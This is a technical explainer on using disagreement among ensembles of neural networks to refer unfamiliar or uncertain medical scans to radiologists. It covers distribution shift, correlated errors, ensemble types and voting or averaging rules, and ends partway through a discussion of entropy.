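# Using disagreement among independently trained networks to exclude unfamiliar medical scans

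## What the filter does and how it is judged

A neural network that reads medical images takes in a scan, such as an MRI of the brain or an X-ray of the breast, and produces a diagnosis or the outline of an organ or tumour. Engineers build it by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the answers doctors or laboratories supplied for a large set of training scans. The network can match a specialist on new scans that resemble the training scans, but it can be badly wrong on scans that differ from them. Its output often gives no sign of the error, because the network computes a probability for any image, even a kind absent from its training.

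One safeguard is to train several networks, called the members of an ensemble, for the same task and compare their answers. If the members support one answer strongly enough, the system reports it. Otherwise, the system abstains, which means it withholds the answer and passes the scan to a radiologist. Researchers also use the terms selective prediction and classification with a reject option. The idea is that training constrains the members' answers on familiar scans but not on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement should identify scans on which no member is reliable.

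### One scan through the filter

*Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* (Leming, Das and Im, 2023) describes one system for detecting Alzheimer's disease in routine brain MRI, built from the records of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Software first resizes the scan to a cube of 96 by 96 by 96 points. Ten independently trained networks then process the same cube, and each outputs two probabilities that add up to 1, one for Alzheimer's and one for its absence. The system averages each probability across the ten networks and chooses the diagnosis with the higher average.

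That higher average, which always lies between 0.5 and 1, is also the consensus score, a measure of how strongly the members support one answer. Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold, here 0.9. It keeps the answer if the score is above the threshold and refuses the scan if the score is below it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that all ten members give one scan a probability of Alzheimer's between 0.93 and 0.99, with an average of 0.96. The system accepts the scan and reports Alzheimer's. For another scan, six members give 0.95 and four give 0.20, which averages to 0.65. A system without a filter would report Alzheimer's here too, since 0.65 is more than half, but the filter sends the scan to a radiologist.

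Other systems use a different score and add further conditions. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained five networks to judge whether a lump in the thyroid gland needs a needle biopsy. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, a design from 2017 called a deep ensemble. Their score, mutual information, measures the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the networks. Unlike a consensus score, it rises with disagreement, so the system sends an image to a radiologist when the value is too high. For the remaining images, the system suggests no biopsy if the average probability of cancer is low, recommends a biopsy if it is high, and sends anything in between to the radiologist. Of 5,000 images, the system suggested no biopsy for 8.9%, recommended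 a biopsy for 60%, and sent 31.1% for review. These shares would differ in a clinic, because 71.5% of the images in this collection showed cancer.

The thyroid system can therefore refuse a case either because its members disagree or because they all rate the possible answers as about equally likely.

### Why networks fail on scans from elsewhere

Training rewards any pattern in the images that correlates with the right answer, even if it has nothing to do with disease. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, treat a scan as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy that is also affected by the scanner, its resolution and contrast, and the protocol the operator followed. In their hypothetical example, a team trains a network to find prostate cancer on sharp images from a research scanner with a 3-tesla magnetic field, mostly from younger men,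 and then deploys it on ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. The new images differ in quality, and the new patients' prostates differ in size and appearance. Because these differences occur together, the network may treat image quality itself as a predictor of cancer.

One such shortcut has been measured in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many X-rays with this diagnosis show one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier test of a network trained on NIH-CXR14, a large public collection. The network's AUROC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. AUROC is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Untreated patients most need the diagnosis, but their X-rays don't show a drain that the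 network could use as a cue.

*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports that networks can often identify the dataset or institution an image came from, using traces of the acquisition process that have no clinical meaning. These traces also vary a good deal within a single country. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected the settings of 498 breast X-ray systems in the United Kingdom and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the workstation software, with several styles of image processing. They also cite a study in which a software upgrade changed the sharpness of the images so slightly that people could hardly see it, but the AI reading those images began to recall about four times as many women for further tests.

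Time alone can have a similar effect. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system silently alongside human readers at two London screening services in 2023, using a threshold based on images from 2016. The system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. It still ranked cancers above healthy breasts as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the old and new data, but the old threshold no longer suited the new data.

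### Kinds of unfamiliar scan

A scan is out-of-distribution if it differs from the training data in how it was acquired, what it shows, or the kind of patient it comes from. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) distinguishes three sources of failure that matter for a filter.

Acquisition shift is a change of scanner, protocol or site between training and use. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied one commercial program to 22,673 examinations from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. The program scores each examination from 0 to 100, and the researchers flagged every score of 23 or more. This threshold caught 90.5% of cancers on Siemens machines and 65.7% on Philips machines. Only 35 cancers came from the Philips machines, so the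 second figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 48% to 81%). The difference in scores is much more certain. After adjustment for age, breast density and medical history, Philips examinations still scored about 10 points lower on average. An executive of the vendor told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

Image corruption degrades the image while the scanner and patient stay the same. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) produced it deliberately in *Extreme Cardiac MRI Analysis under Respiratory Motion*. They scanned the hearts of 40 healthy volunteers four times in one session on the same machine, asking each volunteer to hold their breath as instructed, hold it for half as long, breathe freely, and breathe hard. The images range from clean to unreadable, and breathing caused the difference because everything else stayed the same.

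In a manifestation shift, the disease takes a form that was absent from the training data, though the image may be technically perfect. Bungert and colleagues simulated this on lung CT scans by keeping nodules with spiky edges out of the training data and then testing on them. They did the same with certain types of skin lesion. The harmless lesions in the skin test set had rough skin and irregular outlines, like the malignant lesions in the training set, and the network classified some of them as malignant with high confidence.

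A hospital's response to a refused scan should depend on why the scan is unfamiliar. A technician can repeat a blurred scan while the patient is still there. A run of refusals after a new scanner arrives suggests that the system needs a new threshold or new training data, and an unusual tumour needs an experienced reader. In practice, these causes are mixed. Castro and colleagues also list changes in the patient population, in how common the disease is, and in how doctors label it. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* describes all five of their types as relevant to the drop in performance it found between institutions. In that study, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third collection.

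### Counting right and wrong answers

Take 100 scans, of which an ensemble answers 80 correctly. The filter refuses 40 of them, and 15 of those 40 had wrong answers.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Refused | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of scans for which the system gives an answer, here 60%. Retained accuracy is the accuracy on those accepted scans. The ensemble got 55 of the 60 right, or 92%, compared with 80% without the filter. The filter does not improve the networks themselves. If it had refused 40 scans at random, it would have removed about 8 wrong answers and 32 right ones, and accuracy on the rest would have stayed at 80%. The 12-point gain therefore reflects how much better than chance the consensus score identifies errors. The drawback is that a radiologist now has to read 25 refused scans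 that the ensemble had answered correctly.

The 5 wrong answers that got through are silent failures, the most dangerous cell of the table, because the system has in effect presented them as reliable. In the thyroid study, 14 of the 3,574 images that showed cancer passed both gates, and the system suggested no biopsy. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes another case, from a Dutch study of breast screening. In that scheme, an AI decides alone when its estimated uncertainty is low, and two radiologists read the remaining examinations. The AI was certain for 38% of all examinations. Of the cancers that the original screening had found, the scheme would have missed one because the AI was confident but wrong. It was an early cancer in a 52-year-old woman, visible as specks of calcium, and the first of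 the two radiologists had also passed it as normal.

Right and wrong are enough for a diagnosis. An outline of an organ is right to a degree, and for outlines the usual measure is the Dice score, which compares the area or volume *X* that the network marked with the area or volume *Y* that an expert marked:

Dice = 2 × |*X* ∩ *Y*| / (|*X*| + |*Y*|)

The Dice score is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. If each outline encloses 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 160/200, or 0.8. Identical outlines score 1 and outlines that do not touch score 0. What counts as a good score depends on the structure. In the competition that Wang and colleagues ran on their heart scans, the best entries reached about 0.94 for the blood-filled left chamber and 0.87 for the heart muscle, which is so thin that a small error at the edge removes a large part of the overlap.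 The organisers excluded the most badly blurred images from this test because they had no reliable expert outlines for them. For a filter on outlines, the average Dice score of the accepted scans replaces retained accuracy, and a silent failure is an accepted outline that scores below a limit the researchers must choose.

### What a reported gain leaves open

A high retained accuracy means little without the coverage. Raising the threshold usually increases accuracy and reduces coverage, a trade-off that researchers plot as a risk-coverage curve. Almost any filter with some skill can therefore achieve high accuracy if it rejects enough scans. Leming and colleagues report both numbers: their filtered system was right on 90.2% of the scans it accepted, and it accepted 5,564 of 18,914, or 29%. They acknowledge that this excludes over two-thirds of the data.

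It also matters whether the filter refused scans because they were unfamiliar or because they were hard to diagnose. The 40 refused scans in the invented example might all have come from a newly installed scanner, or they might have come from the usual scanner and shown early, uncertain signs of disease that radiologists would also hesitate over. The table and the 92% would be the same in both cases. But if the hospital replaced its equipment, a filter that reacts to unfamiliar images would start refusing scans, while one that reacts only to borderline disease might accept most of them, including those classified wrongly.

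A filter can raise accuracy even when none of the scans are unfamiliar. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a filter for brain tumour MRI that runs a single network repeatedly with random parts switched off, instead of training several networks. Every test scan came from the same collection as the training data. Refusing the least certain 5% of scans raised accuracy from about 96.3% to 98.0%, which means that those scans contained roughly half of all the errors. The Dutch screening study also suggests that filters can pick out scans that are difficult but not unfamiliar. Its AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. Dense tissue is a common difficulty for human readers, and 45% of the women in the Swiss programme had it.

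Leming and colleagues interpret an average near 0.5 as a sign that a scan is out-of-distribution. Ten networks that each score a familiar scan near 0.5 would produce the same average. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need to run the filter on a test set whose unfamiliar scans are already known, then count how many unfamiliar and how many familiar scans it excludes.

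## Why separately trained networks disagree, and why they can all be wrong together

A filter that compares answers can catch an error only if at least one network gives a different answer. Separately trained networks often disagree on unfamiliar scans. But networks in an ensemble usually share the same training scans, labels and design, so they also make many of the same mistakes. When they all make the same mistake on a scan, the filter can't detect it, and the result is a silent failure.

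### Where the differences come from

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in thousands of small steps, each based on a few training scans. A modern network has so many weights that countless combinations fit the training scans about equally well. The combination a training run reaches depends on its starting weights and on every step after that.

Engineers can therefore make members differ in several ways. They can change the random starting weights, the order of the training scans, or the augmentation, meaning the random flips, crops and brightness shifts that the software applies to training scans to add variety. They can also use different architectures (the arrangement of a network's layers) or train each member on a different subset of the scans. A deep ensemble varies only the starting weights, the order and the augmentation.

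Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed this design in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Earlier ensembles commonly used bagging, which trains each member on a random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement. If the set and the sample each contain *N* examples, a given example has a 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*N* chance of being drawn at least once. This is about 63% when *N* is large, so each member misses more than a third of the examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse, and that random starting weights and shuffled data provided enough variety. They recommended training five networks, each on the whole set.

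In one test, researchers trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then gave it letters. As they added networks, the averaged probabilities for the letters spread more evenly over the ten digits, which is what a filter needs. The members agreed most on the letter I. It was as foreign to the training set as Q, but it has the features that the networks use to recognise a 1, so they gave similar answers. The same can happen with other unfamiliar inputs because, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on engineering simulations, explains, ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison between a new input and the training inputs. Engineers therefore have to test whether the members disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

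The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for estimating a network's uncertainty. Their apparent advantage narrows when the individual networks are well calibrated, meaning their probabilities match how often they are right.

### Equal on familiar images, different on new ones

Underspecification means that the training data and the usual test do not determine how a network will behave elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment with ten networks that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. All ten started from a network already trained on everyday photographs and differed only in their random weights at the start of fine-tuning. The researchers tested them on 3,712 standard test images and 287 images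 from a type of camera absent from the training data. The networks' AUROCs varied more on the new camera, and the difference was larger than the smaller sample would easily explain (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

The same paper measured disagreement among 50 networks that recognise everyday objects. On familiar photographs of 113 kinds of object, two networks gave different answers 24.5% of the time on average. On photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings and positions, they differed 50.9% of the time, and a filter uses this increase to detect unfamiliar images.

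Disagreement increased on the unfamiliar images, but agreement also became much less reliable. The networks were right on only 25.9% of the unusual photographs, yet two of them agreed on 49.1%. They cannot both have been right on more than 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23.2% of the photographs, nearly half of those on which they agreed. By the same reasoning, between 10% and 19% of agreements were wrong on the full set of familiar test photographs.

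In medical imaging, underspecification often appears as differences between training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to a statistical model of how often researchers wrongly claim that one medical network outperforms another. Starting every member from the same pretrained network reduces the variety, because members fine-tuned this way tend to settle on closely related solutions, according to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025). Some variety can survive, since the ten retinal networks also started from one pretrained network and still differed on the new camera.

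### How often five members share an error

Engineers call networks independently trained if no training run uses the results of another. Statistical independence is a much stronger condition. It requires that knowing one network is wrong about a scan does not change the probability that the others are wrong.

If five networks each err on 20% of scans and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong on 0.2⁵ of the scans, or 0.03%, and all five will be right on 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. When the question has only two possible answers, networks that are wrong on the same scan give the same answer, so a system that accepts only unanimous results would accept the scans in both groups. It would accept about a third of all scans and almost never make a mistake on them.

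In reality some scans are harder than others. A beta-binomial model represents this by giving each scan its own probability that a member gets it wrong. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, here with an average of 20%, and the more they vary between scans, the more the members' errors correlate. Suppose the correlation between any two members is 0.5. The first member is wrong on 20% of scans. If it is wrong, the scan is probably a hard one, and the chance that the second member is also wrong rises to 60%. After two errors the chance for the third is 73%, then 80% for the fourth and 84% for the fifth. Multiplying these gives

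(0.2/1) × (1.2/2) × (2.2/3) × (3.2/4) × (4.2/5) = 0.059

All five members are now wrong on 5.9% of scans, about 185 times the rate we would expect if their errors were independent. By a similar calculation, all five are right on 61.3% of scans.

| | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five wrong | 0.03% | 5.9% | 12.0% |
| All five right | 32.8% | 61.3% | 70.9% |
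| Coverage (unanimous answers) | 32.8% | 67.2% | 82.8% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.1% | 8.8% | 14.4% |

When the networks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the system accepts twice as many scans as it would if the errors were independent, and 8.8% of its accepted answers are wrong. High coverage can therefore result from networks making the same mistakes. At a correlation of 1, the five networks would behave as one, and the filter would accept every scan, including all those they get wrong.

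The value of 0.5 is illustrative, but the 0.74 in the last column comes from a measurement. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, tested networks that outline structures in medical images and counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score fell in roughly the lowest third. They converted the average correlation *ρ* between the failures of *M* members into an effective size:

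effective size = *M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ*)

An ensemble's effective size is the number of independent networks whose average would vary as much as the ensemble's. In one experiment, five networks were each trained on a different subset of eye photographs to outline the optic cup, a hollow where the nerve leaves the eye. On 95 photographs from an eye centre that had supplied no training images, their effective size was 1.264, which implies a correlation of about 0.74. That value is only a rough guide for a diagnosis with a 20% error rate, because it came from outlining and a different definition of failure. But it suggests that assuming a correlation of 0.5 is not pessimistic for networks of the same design in a new hospital.

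More varied designs help, though less than you would expect from their number. Choi and colleagues also took 11 publicly available encoders, the parts of a network that turn an image into numerical features, and trained only a small final layer on top of each. Across five tasks, the Dice scores of networks with the same encoder, or with encoders from one closely related release, had average correlations of 0.87 to 0.96, compared with 0.23 to 0.68 for other pairs. Groups of four different encoders had average effective sizes from 1.56, for polyps in the bowel, to 2.92, for the optic disc. When the researchers trained the encoders as well, the effective size for the optic cup fell from 2.42 to about 1.7. Training the different encoders on the same images appears to have made their failures more alike.

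Some shared errors come from the images themselves. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained 25 networks to classify close-up photographs of skin lesions, using five architectures and five divisions of the data. All 25 networks misclassified the same 823 images. When the researchers shuffled each network's errors at random among the images, all 25 typically had between 0 and 3 misclassified images in common. The researchers showed six dermatologists 190 of the 823 images, together with 80 that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists' diagnoses matched the recorded label for 29.6% of the misclassified images and 66.2% of the others.

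Wrong labels probably explain few of these shared errors, because laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed the labels of 245 of the 254 difficult images whose labels the researchers could trace. Poor focus explains some of the errors. The study had eight possible diagnoses, so the models could all be wrong and still disagree, and a filter might have caught some of these cases. With only two possible diagnoses, models that were all wrong would have agreed, and the filter would have caught none. Outside skin imaging, ensembles have also been unanimously wrong about brain haemorrhages and overconfident in their outlines of kidney tumours.

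### Deep ensembles and cross-validation ensembles

The five networks in the optic-cup experiment formed a cross-validation ensemble. In five-fold cross-validation, engineers divide the data into five parts and train five networks, leaving out a different part each time so they can test each network on scans not used to train it. The popular outlining software nnU-Net does this by default. Researchers often reuse the five networks as an ensemble because they are already trained.

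Networks in a cross-validation ensemble can also disagree because each one trains without a different part of the data. Suppose five networks are trained this way on a set with only a few examples of a rare tumour, most of them in one part. The network that trained without that part may disagree with the other four on the next such tumour, even if networks trained on all the data would agree. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 studies of uncertainty in medical outlines, published between 2020 and 2025. Ten used cross-validation ensembles, and seven of those called them deep ensembles. Three used real deep ensembles, and one used members trained with different error measures. A reader who relies on the label alone could therefore credit deep ensembles with results from a different method.

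Kirscher and colleagues compared cross-validation ensembles with deep ensembles. They trained five members of each kind with the same nnU-Net settings on MRI scans of the pelvis, CT scans of the abdomen and photographs of the retina. Each cross-validation member trained on 80% of the available data, and each deep-ensemble member trained on all of it. The two kinds produced almost equally good outlines, with average Dice scores within 0.006 of each other on every dataset.

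The researchers measured calibration error, the gap between the ensemble's confidence in its labels for points in the image and how often those labels were correct. To test the filter, they ranked the scans by how much the members' outlines differed and computed the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), using 1 minus the Dice score as the risk. Lower is better for both measures. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

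| Dataset | Calibration error, cross-validation | Calibration error, deep ensemble | AURC, cross-validation | AURC, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic MRI | 0.193 (0.175–0.211) | 0.167 (0.147–0.187) | 0.097 (0.089–0.138) | 0.093 (0.087–0.139) |
| Abdominal CT | 0.196 (0.187–0.208) | 0.183 (0.175–0.193) | 0.046 (0.039–0.054) | 0.044 (0.038–0.052) |
| Retinal photographs | 0.199 (0.195–0.203) | 0.179 (0.177–0.182) | 0.057 (0.052–0.062) | 0.055 (0.051–0.059) |

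The deep ensembles had better calibration on all three datasets, and the differences were statistically significant. Their AURC was also lower each time, but by only 0.002 to 0.004, and none of those differences was significant. AURC also falls when the outlines improve, and on the pelvic scans the gain in Dice score was larger than the gain in AURC. Kirscher and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for deciding which scans to refer to a human, which the calibration results support more clearly than the AURC results do. The comparison also does not separate the effect of sharing one training set from that of having more data per member.

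On the CT scans and the retinal photographs, the uncertain regions from cross-validation ensembles matched slightly better with the places where human experts had drawn different outlines.

Neither kind was consistently better on unfamiliar scans. The researchers had held back three sets: 4 pelvic scans from another site, 23 CT scans with cysts that distort the outline of an organ, and 95 retinal photographs from the Magrabi eye centre, which Choi and colleagues also used. The deep ensemble's AURC was better by 0.026 on the pelvic scans (interval from 0.007 worse to 0.081 better) and by 0.002 on the CT scans (0.000 to 0.006 better), but worse by 0.043 on the retinal photographs (0.117 worse to 0.003 better). The deep ensembles still tended to be better calibrated. But the data do not settle which kind to use for ranking scans from a new hospital, which is the filter's main purpose, and four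 pelvic scans are too few to do so. The deep ensemble also requires extra training, whereas engineers usually train the cross-validation networks anyway.

### Training members to disagree

If random differences do not produce enough disagreement on unfamiliar scans, engineers can train the networks to disagree on them. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, in *Novel disease detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, address the problem that the networks in an ordinary ensemble often give an unfamiliar image the same incorrect label. Their method needs a batch of scans from the place where the system will work, such as all the X-rays a hospital took in one week. The scans need no labels, and nobody has to know which are unfamiliar.

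The method starts with copies of a network that can already do the task. Engineers label every scan in the new batch "healthy" for one copy and "diseased" for another, then continue training each copy on the original scans and the new batch together. Many of these labels are false. If a new scan resembles the original scans, a copy takes a long time to fit a false label for it, because the copy is also training on the originals' correct labels. An unfamiliar scan resembles none of the originals, so each copy quickly learns whichever label the engineers assigned. The engineers stop training when accuracy on a separate set of familiar, correctly labelled scans begins to fall. At that point the copies should disagree on the unfamiliar scans and still agree on the familiar ones. If training continued, the copies could fit all the false labels and disagree on every scan in the new batch.

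Țifrea and colleagues tested whether the method could detect diseases absent from the training data. Its AUROC was 0.77 on side-view chest X-rays and 0.91 on retinal images, while the best of four other detectors reached 0.55 and 0.70. On a collection of frontal chest X-rays it was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, and the other detectors did little better. Training networks to disagree can therefore also fail when a new disease looks enough like the familiar ones. Most methods did well at the much easier task of recognising the wrong kind of image, such as a frontal X-ray among side views.

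The Detectron, a test introduced by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, uses trained disagreement for a different purpose, to check whether a network already in use is still reliable on a new group of patients.

1. Take a small unlabelled batch from the new site and record the existing network's answers.
2. Train a new network to answer correctly on the original training data and to contradict the existing network on the batch. With *n* images in the batch, each contradiction has a weight of 1/(*n* + 1), so contradicting the whole batch is worth less than one correct training example.
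3. Remove the images on which the new network succeeded in disagreeing, and train another network on the remainder, up to a total of five.
4. Calculate the share of the batch on which any of these networks disagreed.
5. Repeat the procedure 100 times with batches of familiar images, and raise an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than in 95% of those runs.

A network can contradict the old answers on unfamiliar images and remain accurate on the training data, because the training data do not determine the answers there. This is much harder on familiar images. The researchers tried the test on microscope images of lymph nodes, in which the task is to find cancer that has spread. The images came from a hospital that had supplied no training data. With 10 images, the Detectron detected the change in 97% of trials. A test based on disagreement within an ordinary deep ensemble detected it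 in 10%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and in 13% with 50 images. When the researchers instead used the entropy of the ensemble's averaged probabilities, which measures how evenly they spread over the possible answers, the ensemble detected the change in 82% of trials with 50 images. The members' probabilities had shifted even though their final answers rarely conflicted.

The loss that trains the Detectron's networks has a flaw, which Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, identified. With *K* possible answers, where *y* is the existing network's answer and *p* the new network's probability for an answer, the loss on the new batch is

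−(1/(*K* − 1)) × Σ log *p*(*c*), summed over every answer *c* other than *y*

This rewards the new network for spreading its probability evenly across the alternatives. Suppose there are five answers, and the training data pull towards *y* half as strongly as the new batch pulls away from it. The best compromise gives *y* a probability of 1/3 and each of the other four answers 1/6. The network's top answer is still *y*, so the test records agreement when it should have found disagreement. Marchant and colleagues replaced the loss with −log(1 − *p*(*y*)), which penalises only the probability of *y* and lets the network put the other two-thirds on a single answer. On patient records with five grades of heart disease, their version detected a change with an AUROC of 0.908, up from 0.821, using batches of 10 patients. Both versions were nearly perfect with batches of 50. The two losses are identical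 when there are only two answers, so the flaw does not affect the lymph-node result or a yes-or-no diagnosis such as Alzheimer's.

The Detectron also needs the original training data each time it runs, which may be a problem if the developer cannot share patients' scans with the hospital. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, a later monitor that also relies on disagreement but needs no training data once it is in use. Its detection rate varied more from run to run.

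An ordinary deep ensemble or cross-validation ensemble needs no data from the new site, so it can score the first scan from a new machine. Regularized disagreement first needs an unlabelled batch from the site, and can then score individual scans, including later ones. The Detectron and D3M also need unlabelled data from the new site, but they assess those data as a whole. They can detect that a hospital's network has become unreliable on a new scanner, but cannot identify which patients' scans to refuse.

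## Rules for turning several answers into one decision

For each scan, an ensemble produces a list of probabilities, and a rule turns that list into a decision to report an answer or refuse the scan. Different rules can accept different scans from the same outputs. If ten networks all give disease a probability of 0.85, the scan passes a rule that requires a unanimous vote but fails one that requires an average of at least 0.9. If nine networks give 1.0 and one gives 0.0, the scan fails the first rule and passes the second.

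Let *M* be the number of members, *p*ₘ the probability of disease predicted by member *m*, and *p̄* the average of these probabilities. Member *m* votes for disease if *p*ₘ is above 0.5 and against it if *p*ₘ is below 0.5.

### Counting votes

A majority vote accepts an answer when more than half of the *M* networks give it. This rule is a poor way to exclude unfamiliar scans. With two possible answers, an odd number of networks always produces a majority, so no scan is excluded. With ten networks, a scan is excluded only when they split five to five.

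Unanimity accepts an answer only if all *M* members vote for it. A *k*-of-*n* rule accepts an answer if at least *k* of the *n* members vote for it. If nine networks give 1.0 and one gives 0.0, a nine-of-ten rule accepts the scan, but unanimity refuses it.

All three rules ignore how confident the members are. Ten members that each give a probability of 0.51 are as unanimous as ten at 0.99. If five of the members at 0.51 move to 0.49, the unanimous vote becomes a tie, although the probabilities have hardly changed.

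Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, used votes to check a commercial product that looks for bleeding in head CT scans and whose internal workings the hospital cannot inspect. They trained five networks of different designs to do the same task and counted how many agreed with the product. Under their rule, radiologists should have less confidence in a reported bleed if two or fewer networks agreed, and in a report of no bleed only if none agreed.

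All five networks agreed with the product on 1,617 of 2,919 scans, and the product was right on 1,479 of those. A filter that accepted only scans with full agreement would have had 55% coverage and 91.5% retained accuracy, compared with 79.7% accuracy for the product on all scans. The other 138 accepted scans would have been silent failures. Most showed either an extremely faint bleed or something that closely resembled one.

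### The *k*-of-*n* algorithm of 2019

Salman, Payrovnaziri and colleagues (2019), in *Consensus-based Interpretable Deep Neural Networks with Application to Mortality Prediction*, proposed a *k*-of-*n* rule that also takes confidence into account. It has two settings, the number *k* and a probability threshold *p*ₜ:

1. Run all *n* networks on the input and record each network's probability for each possible answer.
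2. For each answer, take the *k* highest probabilities and keep the lowest of them.
3. Find the answer for which this kept value is largest.
4. If the value is above *p*ₜ, give that answer. Otherwise, reject the input as ambiguous.

If nine networks give disease a probability of 1.0 and one gives it 0.0, then with *k* = 9 and *p*ₜ = 0.9 the algorithm outputs "disease", because the ninth-highest probability is 1.0 for disease and 0.0 for no disease. With *k* = 10, the kept value is 0.0 for both answers, so the algorithm rejects the scan. It also rejects a scan if all ten networks give disease a probability of 0.85, because the kept value is then 0.85 for every *k*. Lowering *p*ₜ to 0.8 would make the algorithm accept that scan.

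Salman and colleagues recommended setting *k* to *n* or *n* − 1 and *p*ₜ to at least 0.5. They reported that the algorithm rejected irrelevant images in experiments with handwritten digits, but their main test used hospital records. Five networks predicted whether intensive-care patients who had had a heart attack would die within a year. Each network alone was right for 73% to 77% of patients. With a low *p*ₜ, requiring all five to agree gave an accuracy of about 86% on the 67% of patients it accepted. Requiring four to agree gave about 81% on the 88% it accepted.

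The paper compares the 86% with 78% for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. But logistic regression gave a result for every patient, while the consensus rule left out a third, so the comparison does not show that the networks are better.

Salman and colleagues also argued that accidental features of single networks cannot recur consistently in several of them, so adding networks should reduce the effect of these features exponentially. This may be true of accidents of one training run, but not of errors the networks share. If five networks with 75% accuracy made independent errors, they would agree on about 24% of patients and all be wrong on 0.1%. The reported figures imply that the study's networks agreed on about 67% and were all wrong on about 9%.

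### How the number of members limits a vote

Five members can give the leading answer only 60%, 80% or 100% of the votes, so requiring 90% agreement means requiring all five to agree. Coverage therefore changes in jumps. In the heart-attack study, it rose from about 67% to 88% when *k* fell from five to four, and vote counting alone could not produce anything in between. With ten members, the agreement threshold can move in steps of 10 percentage points. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that most deep ensembles have only five to ten members because each one takes a lot of computation to train.

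A small ensemble is also more likely to agree by chance. Salman and colleagues found that networks respond almost randomly to irrelevant inputs. If each vote on such an input were an independent coin toss, the chances of accepting it would be as follows.

| Rule | Chance of accidental acceptance |
|---|---|
| Four of five | 37.5% |
| Five of five | 6.3% |
| Nine of ten | 2.1% |
| Ten of ten | 0.2% |

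Real networks share training data, so they probably agree by accident on unfamiliar scans more often than this. In the head CT study, detection of the product's errors improved as the number of networks rose from one to four. Adding a fifth improved one of the two measures but made little difference to the other.

A threshold on probabilities, such as *p*ₜ in the 2019 algorithm or a threshold on an average, avoids the jumps because it can take any value.

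### Averaging the probabilities

The mean-probability rule accepts a scan if

max(*p̄*, 1 − *p̄*) ≥ *t*

The left side is the consensus score and *t* is the threshold. In the Alzheimer's system, Leming and colleagues set *t* to 0.9, which they describe as an arbitrary value chosen to balance accuracy against the number of scans kept.

An average above 0.90 does not require unanimous agreement, although the caption of their results table equates the two. If nine networks give 1.0 and one gives 0.05, the average is 0.905. Even if the dissenting network gives 0.0, the average is exactly 0.90 and passes, because the system removes only averages below the threshold. With ten networks, a threshold of 0.9 allows at most one dissenting vote. Only an average of at least 0.95, or 1 − 1/(2*M*) for *M* networks, guarantees that there is none. Ten networks that all give 0.85 agree completely but still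 fail the threshold.

The decision can also depend on whether the system averages probabilities or logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Suppose nine networks give a probability of 0.99 and one gives 0.01. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.892, which is below a 0.9 threshold. Averaging the logits and converting the result to a probability gives 0.975, which passes.

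Another rule uses the entropy of the average probabilities. For two answers, with probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*, entropy is

H(*q*) = −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)

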